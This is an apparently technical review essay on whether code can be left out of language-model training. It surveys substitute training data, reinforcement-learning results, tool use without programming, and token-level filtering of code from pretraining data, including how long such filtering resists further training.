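Suppose a function adds up the digits of a number and repeats this until one digit is left. Given 487, the model would explain that 4 + 8 + 7 is 19, that 1 + 9 is 10, and that 1 + 0 is 1, so the function returns 1. Asked for an input for which the function returns 1, it could suggest 10. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as separating basic parts of reasoning, such as planning the flow of logic and searching through possibilities,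 from code syntax.

Li and colleagues wanted to improve the many kinds of reasoning for which training data is scarce. They found that the exercises always worked better in a separate first stage of training than when mixed in with the rest of the data.

Whatever the gain, these exercises would defeat the purpose of leaving out code, because the model has to read and understand a program even though it answers in English. *CodeReasoner* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter CodeI/O model predicted programs' outputs correctly 60 per cent of the time. There is no score for the same model before this training, so it isn't clear how much of the skill came from the exercises.

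A developer could rewrite each function as a description in English, like the one about digits above, and keep the rest of the exercise unchanged. The model would then practise following a procedure without seeing any code. Waheed and colleagues got poor results with English steps, which is a reason to doubt this would work, but their models were learning to write out solutions, not to follow a given procedure to its result.

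### Artificial sequences before ordinary text

A more radical substitute has no meaning at all. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained models briefly on sequences of symbols generated by simple rules, and only then on ordinary data. The rules included:

- **Nested brackets:** the model continues a sequence such as `([{}])`, in which every bracket has to close in the right order.
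- **Removing repeats:** given 1 2 2, the model has to write 1 2.
- **Sorting:** the model puts a sequence in ascending order.
- **A stack:** the model reads items going onto a pile and coming off the top, and has to list what remains. After 1, 2 and 3 go on and one comes off, the answer is 2, 1.

The stack exercise is very similar to the boxes problem, but without the English. Neither this study nor the team's earlier one tested whether such training helps with problems like the boxes.

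Their first experiments used tiny two-layer models. Training on nested brackets raised accuracy at finding one item in a long list from about 10 per cent to 98 per cent. Shuffling the symbols in the training sequences removed the benefit, so the model must have learned something from their order. Different rules helped with different skills. In the earlier study, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that properly nested brackets helped with this search task, while brackets that matched but overlapped, as in `([{])}`, did not. They could not explain why. They also found that some artificial sequences prepared a small model for multiplication better than ordinary web text did.

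The larger experiments measured how well a model predicts ordinary data after this warm-up. A model trained first on 2.1 million artificial tokens needed 55 per cent as much web text to do as well as one trained on the full 655 million tokens of web text. Each artificial token therefore replaced about 140 tokens of web text. The method also reduced the data needed for code to 67 per cent of the usual amount, and for mathematics to 86 per cent. The benefits persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and on later tests of language and common sense.

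The savings are impressive, but the training runs were very short. The largest used about 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what the K2-Horizon flagship trained on. Saving a few hundred million tokens early on may make no difference to a model trained on thousands of times more. Jiang and colleagues also did not compare the warm-up with an equal amount of code, so it is unclear whether models learn the same things from both.

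The warm-up contains no programming language, and a model trained on it alone could not write a program. But it makes programming easier to learn. A 124-million-parameter model that trained on code after the warm-up solved some of the beginner's exercises in MBPP, while the same model without the warm-up solved none in up to 80 attempts. A developer who replaced code with artificial sequences could end up with a model that cannot program but learns to do so unusually quickly.

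Jiang and colleagues also tested which layers carried the warm-up's benefit by keeping the warmed-up weights in only some layers and resetting the rest to random values. Keeping the attention layers worked best for pure code, while keeping the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, worked best for English. This is a small piece of evidence that code and English draw on partly different mechanisms. But it concerns what helps a small model start learning, and a large trained model may be organised differently.

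### Worked reasoning in pretraining

The most straightforward substitute is text in which someone reasons through a problem. Developers usually add this after pretraining. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested whether it works better earlier. They trained four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One received only a general collection of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with worked answers replaced a fifth of that collection. These are the average scores after pretraining:

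| Worked answers in pretraining | Mathematics | Science and knowledge | Code | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 47.1 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Small set, high quality | 52.6 | 46.9 | 44.3 | 76.1 |
| Large set, varied | 75.6 | 54.4 | 49.9 | 76.5 |
| Both sets | 72.4 | 54.5 | 52.6 | 76.8 |

The gain in mathematics is far larger than any gain researchers have found from adding code. Everyday reasoning hardly changed. Over half of the large set was mathematics, so much of the benefit probably came from training on problems like those in the tests.

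The advantage of seeing worked answers in pretraining also lasted through later training. Akter and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on worked answers, and gave the model that had seen none in pretraining twice as much fine-tuning. It still averaged only 34.0, compared with 37.3 for the weakest of the others and 51.0 for the strongest. After reinforcement learning, it trailed the strongest by almost 19 points. Worked answers meant to make up for missing code should therefore be included in pretraining, although the comparison is uneven because the models that saw them early also saw far more of them.

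As it stands, this data would teach a model to program. Code makes up 17 per cent of the large set and 21 per cent of the small one, and the general collection also contains code. After reinforcement learning, the strongest model solved 32.4 per cent of the contest problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model without worked answers in pretraining.

A developer could remove the coding problems and keep the mathematics and science, which make up most of both sets. Judging by the results of Shao and colleagues and of Hassid and colleagues, the remaining worked answers would teach very little programming. Akter and colleagues did not try this, and all four of their models were trained on a general collection that included code, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on a model already knowing some code. Two trillion-token training runs without code, one with worked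 answers and one without, would show whether worked answers can replace code. Of the substitutes tested so far, worked answers have the largest measured gains in reasoning and are among the easiest to separate from programming.

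## Doing without code in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and use

After pretraining, mathematics, puzzles and even ordinary conversation can supply most of what code contributes to reasoning. The main contrary evidence is a 2026 experiment in which training on a few thousand coding problems made a model much better at competition mathematics and planning. Even a model that reasons well loses some abilities in use if it cannot program, because many tasks are easiest to do by writing a short program.

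### Why code is so common after pretraining

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's attempts. Code is convenient for this because a computer can run the program and check whether it passes a set of tests. Mathematics problems with known answers can be scored in a similar way.

In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training software compares each attempt with the others:

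advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on skills a model already has to some degree, so whether the model saw code in pretraining matters a great deal.

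Code is an imperfect source of reward. *AceReason-Nemotron* had to discard problems with several valid answers, and any whose tests might pass a faulty program or fail a correct one. This and other filtering left 8,520 coding problems.

### Code in instruction tuning

The broadest study of code at the instruction-tuning stage is by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models*. They started with about 46,000 conversations between people and AI systems, removed those about mathematics, and made three sets of about 10,000: one without code, one with half code and one with only code. They fine-tuned six base models on each set and tested them on twelve reasoning tasks. These are the average scores:

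| Model | No code | Half code | All code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 23.2 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.7 | 29.2 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.0 | 43.9 | 52.3 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 42.2 | 44.9 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.3 | 23.7 | 30.0 |

Every model did better with code, but the benefit depended on the kind of task. Code helped the Llama 1 and 2 models most with symbolic tasks, such as joining the last letters of several names or reversing a list. It also helped with logical tasks, though going from half code to all code added little. On arithmetic word problems, the models did best with no code or half code.

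Zhang and colleagues argue that code improved the models' reasoning rather than just letting them solve problems by programming. Of the questions that the code-tuned model got right and the model tuned without code got wrong, the code-tuned model answered 81 per cent in plain text for Llama 1 and 91 per cent for Llama 2. This count leaves out questions that only the model tuned without code got right. Some of the improvement did come from programming, since on symbolic tasks, where the gains were largest, the Llama 1 model used code in 36 per cent of its corrections.

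Like the models in Waheed and colleagues' experiments, all six had presumably learned code in pretraining. Leaving code out of instruction tuning would make such a model somewhat worse at manipulating symbols but probably no worse at arithmetic.

### Training on real software repairs

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to repair software. The model received a bug report and files from a real GitHub project, and had to write the changes. The training software rewarded each answer without running the code. A badly formatted answer scored −1, and any other answer scored from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the text of its changes matched the developers' own repair.

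Wei and colleagues compared the result with the original model and with a version fine-tuned on worked repairs, along with general coding and conversation data:

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Predicting a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, one answer format accepted | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, two formats accepted | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
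| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

They conclude that training only on software repairs gave the model general reasoning skills. But most of the 10.5-point gain on MATH came from putting the answer in the required format. When the scoring also accepts a second common format, the gain shrinks to 2.8 points, and the fine-tuned model no longer scores below the original. The gain on MMLU is 0.3 points.

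Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.3, which could already program well, to repair software, and its mathematics improved slightly. They did not train another copy on mathematics or puzzles for comparison, so their experiment does not show that the training had to involve software.

### Exercises the model sets itself

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used no human-written problems. Their model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then practises predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits several input-output examples.

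The model also earns a reward for setting exercises. If it solves an exercise in a share s of its attempts, the reward is 1 − s, unless it always or never solves the exercise, in which case the reward is 0. For an exercise it solves one time in four, the reward is therefore 0.75. This encourages the model to set exercises that are hard but possible.

After this training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average on six mathematics tests rose from 27.5 to 38.4, a large gain for a model that had practised only on code. But other teams had trained the same starting model on mathematics problems, and Zhao, Wu and colleagues list their results too:

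| Training | Mathematics average | Coding average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 52.0 |
| Self-set code exercises | 38.4 | 55.2 |
| 8,500 mathematics problems | 38.5 | 54.0 |
| 57,000 mathematics problems | 41.6 | 55.6 |

Training on mathematics problems improved performance in mathematics at least as much as training on the code exercises did, and the larger set of mathematics problems improved coding about as much as the code exercises. Code worked well as a source of reward here, but it was not necessary.

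The researchers also tried starting from Qwen2.5-Coder, a version with extra code training. It began 3.6 points behind the ordinary model in mathematics and finished 0.7 ahead, which they take as a sign that coding skill amplifies later gains in reasoning. The evidence is weak because two of the six tests have only 30 questions each, and one more correct answer on either would raise the average by almost 0.6 points. The ordinary model had also been trained on plenty of code. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same method raised the mathematics average by only 3.4 points, so the starting model matters a great deal.

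### Comparing sources of reward

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares six sources of reward. Its dataset, Guru, has about 92,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out what a program does). Only the coding problems require running the model's answer as a program. A small language model judges whether science answers match the reference, and software compares final answers in the other domains with known ones. Without coding and simulation, about 70,000 problems would remain.

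Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Scores in mathematics, coding and science rose readily after training in other domains, while scores on puzzles, tables and simulation mostly rose only after training on problems of the same kind. They suggest that the models had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any training brought those skills out. If so, training on code has no special power to improve mathematics at this stage, and a model pretrained without code would have much less programming skill for other training to bring out.

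In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, a Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics and puzzles averaged 49.7 in mathematics and 49.8 on puzzles. When the researchers added coding problems to the training, the averages were 49.8 and 49.7. The *AceReason-Nemotron* team similarly found that training on code after training on mathematics changed scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, by no more than a point.

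Other results are more favourable to code. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on code improved AIME scores, just as training on mathematics improved coding. The best evidence for code comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both copies trained for the same number of steps:

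| Test | Before | Mathematics only | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 25.2 | 31.4 |
| Hard science questions | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 |

The 13-point gain on AIME 2024 is large, and lucky guesses do not explain it, because the researchers averaged 32 attempts at each problem. The six-point gain in planning is also notable because there is little other evidence on code and planning. But the researchers report only one training run for each mixture, and they didn't try adding 5,000 puzzles instead of code. The benefit may have come from variety, or from the difficulty of the added problems, rather than from code.

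It is less clear whether training on code let the model solve AIME problems that it could not solve before. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems from 2024, the original model solved 27 at least once, and the model trained on mathematics and code solved 26. The trained model's higher score on that exam therefore came from more reliably solving problems that the original model could already solve sometimes. On the 2025 exam, the number solved at least once rose from 23 to 27, but training on mathematics alone had already raised it to 25.

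### Would other problems work as well?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model tries. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions and found that training on mathematics reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to that question.

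They also give a mathematical account of how such a change spreads to a new problem. In the simplest case, with one training problem, the new probability of each strategy is proportional to

p × r^c

where p is the strategy's original probability on the new problem, r is the factor by which training multiplied its probability on the training problem, and c measures how similar the two problems look to the model.

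Suppose the model uses algebra on 80 per cent of attempts at either problem and tries every possibility on the other 20. Training reverses these shares on the training problem, so r is 4 for trying every possibility and ¼ for algebra. If c is ½, the new weights are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.8 × ½ = 0.4, so the model uses each strategy half the time on the new problem. This helps if trying every possibility works there, and does harm if only algebra works.

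If coding problems help by rewarding useful strategies, other problems that reward the same strategies should help too. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) offers some support for this. In its experiments, training on artificial tasks improved the model's average performance in mathematics by making it better at choosing an approach, although it still needed training in mathematics to carry out the steps.

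Logic puzzles are a promising substitute for code because software can generate and check them without the model seeing any code. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) used only puzzles for both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The share of very hard olympiad problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16 to 36 per cent. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, training on puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth raised a model's MATH500 score from 56.4 to 68.4. Training on code instead lowered it to 50.8, perhaps because the model formatted its answers badly.

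Training needs to include puzzles because mathematics does not replace them. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports about 97 per cent accuracy on a logic test after training on logic problems, but only about 30 per cent after training on mathematics or science. Mathematics does seem to transfer well to other domains. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares training on mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning, and finds that mathematics transfers best. Its figures are guaranteed minimum accuracies rather than ordinary test scores.

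Formal proofs are a less suitable substitute for code. A proof checker such as Lean gives a very reliable reward, but the model has to write its proofs in a programming language.

Reinforcement learning can also raise mathematics scores when the reward doesn't depend on a definite right answer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 mathematics problems and another on 5,000 conversation prompts. For the conversations, a separate model trained on human preferences scored each response. MATH500 scores rose from 71.6 to 79.8 after training on mathematics and to 79.2 after training on conversation.

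The same training raised HumanEval scores from 58.5 to 82.9 and 82.3, although the mathematics set contained almost no programming. This suggests that a developer can't prevent a model from programming by leaving code out of only the reinforcement learning stage. If a model learned to program in pretraining, almost any later practice may improve its programming.

Every model in these reinforcement learning experiments had probably already seen a lot of code. Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning on mathematics and puzzles works equally well for a model pretrained without code, though the rewards themselves don't require any knowledge of programming.

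### Calculating without a program

Many AI systems solve problems by writing a program, running it and reading the result. A model that cannot program has to calculate in words or use a tool someone else built.

Suppose a saver pays in £2,000 at the start of each year and earns 3.7 per cent interest. How many years will it take to reach £50,000? In words, the model could work through the years:

- After one year, the balance is £2,000 × 1.037 = £2,074.
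- After two years, it is (£2,074 + £2,000) × 1.037 = £4,224.74.
- After 17 years, it is about £47,901, and after 18 years about £51,747, so the answer is 18.

Each line depends on the one before, so a single slip spoils the rest. A program does the same work reliably:

```
balance = 0
years = 0
while balance < 50000:
    balance = (balance + 2000) * 1.037
    years = years + 1
```

With a calculator, the model could make 18 calculations, or rearrange the problem into one formula and solve it with logarithms. It would still have to work out what to calculate, but it wouldn't have to do the arithmetic. For this problem, a calculator is nearly as useful as the program.

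A calculator is much less useful for problems that require checking many cases. There are 633 whole numbers below 10,000 whose digits add up to 20. A short program could count the primes among them instantly, while a model with a calculator might need hundreds of calls. A developer could add a tool for listing primes, but could not foresee every such question.

Small models gain little from writing programs on easy problems. In Shao and colleagues' experiments with 1.3-billion-parameter models, the model trained on code and then mathematics solved 21.9 per cent of GSM8K problems in words and 17.4 per cent with Python. The model trained on code and mathematics together did slightly better with Python, solving 19.7 per cent compared with 17.6 per cent in words. Larger models write better programs, and programs can help more with harder calculations, so these figures probably understate what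 a strong model would lose if it couldn't write programs.

### Calling tools and working on a computer

To use a calculator or a calendar, a model usually writes a request in a strict format, such as `{"tool": "calculator", "expression": "1.037^18"}`. This notation comes from programming, so a developer who removes all code from the training data may also remove most examples of it. But a model doesn't need to know how to write a program to write such a request.

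A model can write code well without reliably following a required format. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the original Llama 3.3 wrote good Python functions, but only 12.2 per cent of its software repairs followed the required format. Fine-tuning raised that share to 96.2 per cent. A developer could teach a model a few request formats through examples, or use software that restricts it to tokens that fit the format.

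Training on code does not always improve tool use either. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen3 model's tool-use score fell from 30.9 to 22.7 after training on mathematics, and adding code lowered it further, to 20.6. A Gemma model trained on the same mathematics improved from 43.3 to 52.6. There is little other evidence on this because earlier studies of transfer trained models without tools, as *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) points out.

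Working as an agent on a computer is harder to separate from programming. Many agents type commands into a terminal, and these commands form a simple programming language. An agent could instead click buttons and fill in forms in a web browser, which requires no code if it receives pages as images or plain text. It would be slow at repetitive work, such as renaming 4,000 files, unless it had a tool for that job.

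Without code, there would be no substitute for agents that repair software. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training a model on 1,700 agentic coding tasks, in one pass, improved it on six other benchmarks. All six also tested coding, so the results don't show whether this training would help an agent that does office work or books travel.

A developer could therefore keep some uses and not others:

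| Use | Possible replacement | What the model would still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and algebra | Calculator and equation solver | Searches through many cases |
| Analysing data | Buttons to sort, filter, average and draw charts | Analyses that the tool's designers did not foresee |
| Email, bookings and search | Fixed request forms | Very little |
| Browsing websites | Clicking and typing | Speed on repetitive work |
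| Building or repairing software | None | The whole task |

The tools need limits, because tools that let the model store a value, test a condition and repeat a step automatically amount to a programming language. Spreadsheet formulas and database queries already come close. A safer design gives the model one fixed operation at a time and makes it choose each next step itself. The savings problem would then take up to 18 calls instead of one program, but the developer would have a record of every step and could block any of them.

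## Filtering code out of the training data

Filtering removes unwanted material before training, so the model never learns from it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content. Their filtered models scored close to chance on medical exams and only slightly worse than usual on biology. The same method would probably leave a model unable to write working programs unaided. That inability is less likely to last, because a model can work out much more of programming than of medicine from the remaining text.

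### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants a model that is good at mathematics but cannot program. Filtering takes six steps:

1. Define the forget domain (programming) and the retain domain (mathematics and everything else), and choose tests for both.
2. Label a sample of text as code or not code, train a small classifier on it, and use the classifier to score the whole collection.
3. Choose a threshold, the score above which text counts as code.
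4. Remove that text and fill the gap with something else.
5. Train a new model on the result, starting from random parameters.
6. Train a twin of the same size on the same amount of unfiltered data, and compare the two models on all the tests.

A low threshold removes nearly all the code but also some ordinary text that looks like code. Raising the threshold keeps more of the ordinary text but lets more code through. Recall is the share of the code that the filter removes, and precision is the share of the removed text that is code.

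The data that replaces the filtered code affects how to interpret a comparison with a model trained on code. If the replacement is mathematics, the extra mathematics alone could explain a better score, as it could in Zhao and colleagues' study of pure code.

Labelling the training data takes little computation. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered out text about biological weapons using a list of suspicious terms and then a classifier, and this filtering added less than 1 per cent to the total computation. Most of the computation goes into training a new model, which is necessary because a filter can't remove anything from a finished one.

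### Where to draw the line

Rathi and Radford defined medical text as roughly what appears in the three sets of medical exam questions they used as tests, so they removed virology and neurology but kept psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. A developer could define code in the same way, by asking whether a kind of text would help a model with a coding test like HumanEval, and what else the model would learn from it.

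Some borderline cases are fairly easy to decide on this basis:

| Material | Example | Sensible treatment | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inside web pages | Five lines of code in a page on statistics | Cut the lines and keep the page | Little, if the explanation makes sense alone |
| Notebooks | Code alternating with text and charts | Cut the code and keep the text | Some worked data analyses, because the text often refers to a missing step |
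| HTML | `<b>Price</b>` | Strip the tags, and remove scripts and web-design tutorials | Building web pages |
| LaTeX, the notation for typesetting formulas | `\frac{a}{b}` | Keep formulas, and remove files that define new commands | Almost nothing |
| Spreadsheet formulas | `=IF(B2>100, B2*0.9, B2)` | Remove formulas that test conditions, and keep simple sums | Some help with office work |

A careless filter would do the most damage by removing LaTeX. LaTeX's backslashes and brackets look like code, but much advanced mathematics is written in it, so a classifier needs plenty of LaTeX in its examples of text to keep. HTML cannot repeat a step or test a condition, so on its own it teaches little about programming.

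Question-and-answer sites are harder to filter. StackExchange has sections on mathematics, grammar and cooking, which a model developer can keep whole. In the programming sections, the English text often contains careful reasoning. An answer might explain that an average comes out wrong because the program counts the last item twice. Cutting the code and keeping the explanations would preserve some of this reasoning. But the explanations also describe what loops and variables do, so a model trained on thousands of them would learn to program more easily.

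The filter should remove pseudocode, because a model that can write it could easily learn to write Python. Algorithm textbooks are a harder choice because much of their content is also mathematics. An example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves a remainder of 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. This method is an algorithm with a loop and a stopping condition, but it is also a standard part of number theory. Removing every such procedure would also remove long division.

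A developer could reasonably remove textbook procedures written as programs and keep those worked through in words or numbers. The model could still describe an algorithm in English, so this filter may not be enough if the developer is worried that the model will speed up AI research. But if the developer removed the textbooks entirely, the model would lose a good deal of discrete mathematics.

The proof checker Lean is also a programming language. The line `def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n` is a program that doubles a number, and `example : double 2 = 4 := rfl` is a proof about that program. A model trained on Lean would learn about functions, data types and recursion, so a developer who wants no programming in the training data has to remove Lean too. The model could still learn from proofs written in words, which are much more common, but it could not write proofs for a computer to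 check, and the developer could not use a proof checker as a source of reward.

### What a small miss rate leaves behind

Even a good filter leaves a lot of code in a large collection. Suppose a collection has a trillion tokens, of which 150 billion are code, and the filter works very well on program files but less well on code surrounded by English. With invented but plausible numbers, the result might be:

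| Where the code is | Code tokens (billion) | Share the filter catches | Code tokens left (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program files | 100 | 99.9% | 0.10 |
| Tutorials, notebooks, question-and-answer pages | 35 | 95% | 1.75 |
| Scattered lines in other web pages | 15 | 80% | 3.00 |
| All | 150 | 96.8% | 4.85 |

The filter misses only about 3 per cent of the code, but that leaves nearly 5 billion tokens. For comparison, Aryabumi and colleagues' text-only model learned a little Python from 8 billion tokens of code in its final training stage. Nearly all the remaining code in this example comes with some explanation, which makes it easier to learn from. To leave only 100 million tokens, the filter would have to catch 99.93 per cent of the code.

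Models can learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, which learned some basic French even though its developers trained it on English web pages that only occasionally quoted a few words of French.

Lowering the threshold would remove more code, but it could also throw away some of the best mathematics in the collection. The structured derivations that improved Zhao and colleagues' models at mathematics were passages that a classifier had mistaken for code. A developer could reduce the risk of losing such derivations by including some among the classifier's examples of text to keep.

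### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the knowledge to remove because even small models learn enough of it to measure. The main domain they wanted to preserve was biology, which is close enough to medicine that an imprecise filter would damage it too. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens.

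Filtering tokens requires labelling each one, and the right label depends on context, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. To get these labels, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable topic. They applied it to an existing model and found 600 medical features. If a token strongly activated at least two of these, they labelled it medical. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" rather than just the last word. Finally, they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a small classifier that needs little compute and uses the text on both sides of each token.

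The labels show that filtering whole documents is crude. The document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in them were medical, so removing them would discard about as much other text as medical text. Only about 23 per cent of all documents contained no medical tokens, so most of the unflagged documents still contained some. Code is probably scattered similarly, with short passages in pages about statistics, engineering or running a small business.

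Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. With loss masking, the model still receives a whole sentence, such as "She took amoxicillin for the infection and went back to work", but the training software ignores its predictions of "amoxicillin" and "infection". The model gets no practice at producing these words, although it can still use them to predict what comes next. With removal, the software also replaces each of these words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them, but the sentence is incomplete.

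Across a wide range of thresholds, filtering tokens harmed models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of ability in medicine. Removing tokens also affected ability in medicine much more than filtering documents did.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown. They measure how badly a filtered model predicts medical text, then estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly:

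slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

The loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. If a filtered model used 1,000 units of computation and an unfiltered model would have reached the same loss after 10, the slowdown is 100. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown on medicine was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods.

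These figures make differences in loss look very large, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If an unfiltered model's loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the computation, then

slowdown = (filtered model's loss / unfiltered model's loss)^(1/α)

where both models have used the same computation. With an α of 0.1, for example, a slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model's loss is 2.4 times as high as the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 30 means that it is 1.4 times as high. Both are serious losses of skill, but the first is not 230 times as serious as the second.

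The figure of 7,000 is also less precise than it looks. Rathi and Radford's largest model has about 30 times as many parameters as their smallest. If the amount of training text grew in proportion, as is usual, the largest model used about 900 times as much computation. A slowdown of 7,000 would then correspond to an unfiltered model smaller than any they trained, so the estimate probably depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

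### Effects on answers and on retained skills

Prediction loss overstates how well loss masking works, because masking means the model isn't trained to predict the words that the test measures. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained their largest models to answer questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

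The open-ended answers were also much worse. According to the paper's main text, the token-filtered models answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, though a chart caption gives a figure as low as a twentieth. Asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with loss masking blamed "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media". It could still write a fluent paragraph, but its answer showed no understanding of what the word meant.

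Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse medical questions, since refusing is better than answering with confident nonsense. After the same refusal training, the model with token removal refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The result for token removal is encouraging for a model without programming skill, because its developer would want it to refuse requests for code rather than make up an answer.

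### Mistakes in the labels

To test how much labelling errors matter, Rathi and Radford reversed a random share of their labels and trained new models with up to 521 million parameters. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold partly made up for a poor classifier, because it removed nearly all the medical text but left some text on other subjects. Larger models could then learn those subjects from what remained, though performance fell somewhat in every subject.

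A token classifier can be trained on rough labels. When Rathi and Radford gave every token in a document or sentence the same label, the resulting classifiers were only slightly worse at picking out medical tokens. For code, a developer could start with program files and novels, which take almost no effort to label, and the resulting classifier would probably also recognise a few lines of Python in a blog post.

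Filtering is much less effective when it misses a large share of the material. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, filtered virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp out of a model's training data, but left half the data unlabelled and therefore unfiltered. On average, the model predicted text from these four domains as well as an unfiltered model 85 per cent of the way through its training. Half the material was evidently enough for the model to learn most of what it would have learned from all of it.

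Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford began filtering 40 per cent of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective. A developer who removes code only from the later, more carefully chosen training data will therefore achieve much less than one who removes it from the start.

### How long the effect lasts

Filtering is harder to undo with further training than unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Rathi and Radford trained their models further on medical research articles until the models predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did. For the largest models, this took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, a leading unlearning method. It took three times as much as RMU after loss masking, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

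The amounts are tiny in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment with their own models and reported how many tokens each needed to catch up. At about a billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel, and the model with token removal needed 230,000. Each had been pretrained on about 20 billion tokens.

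Part of this quick recovery may come from learning style rather than medical knowledge. The unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so a filtered model trained further on research articles soon gains an advantage in predicting their style. It could catch up on prediction loss and still be unable to pass a medical exam. Still, a slowdown in the thousands does not mean that restoring the skill takes thousands of times as much work, because the slowdown compares two models trained from scratch, whereas someone restoring the skill starts with a model that has already learned language.

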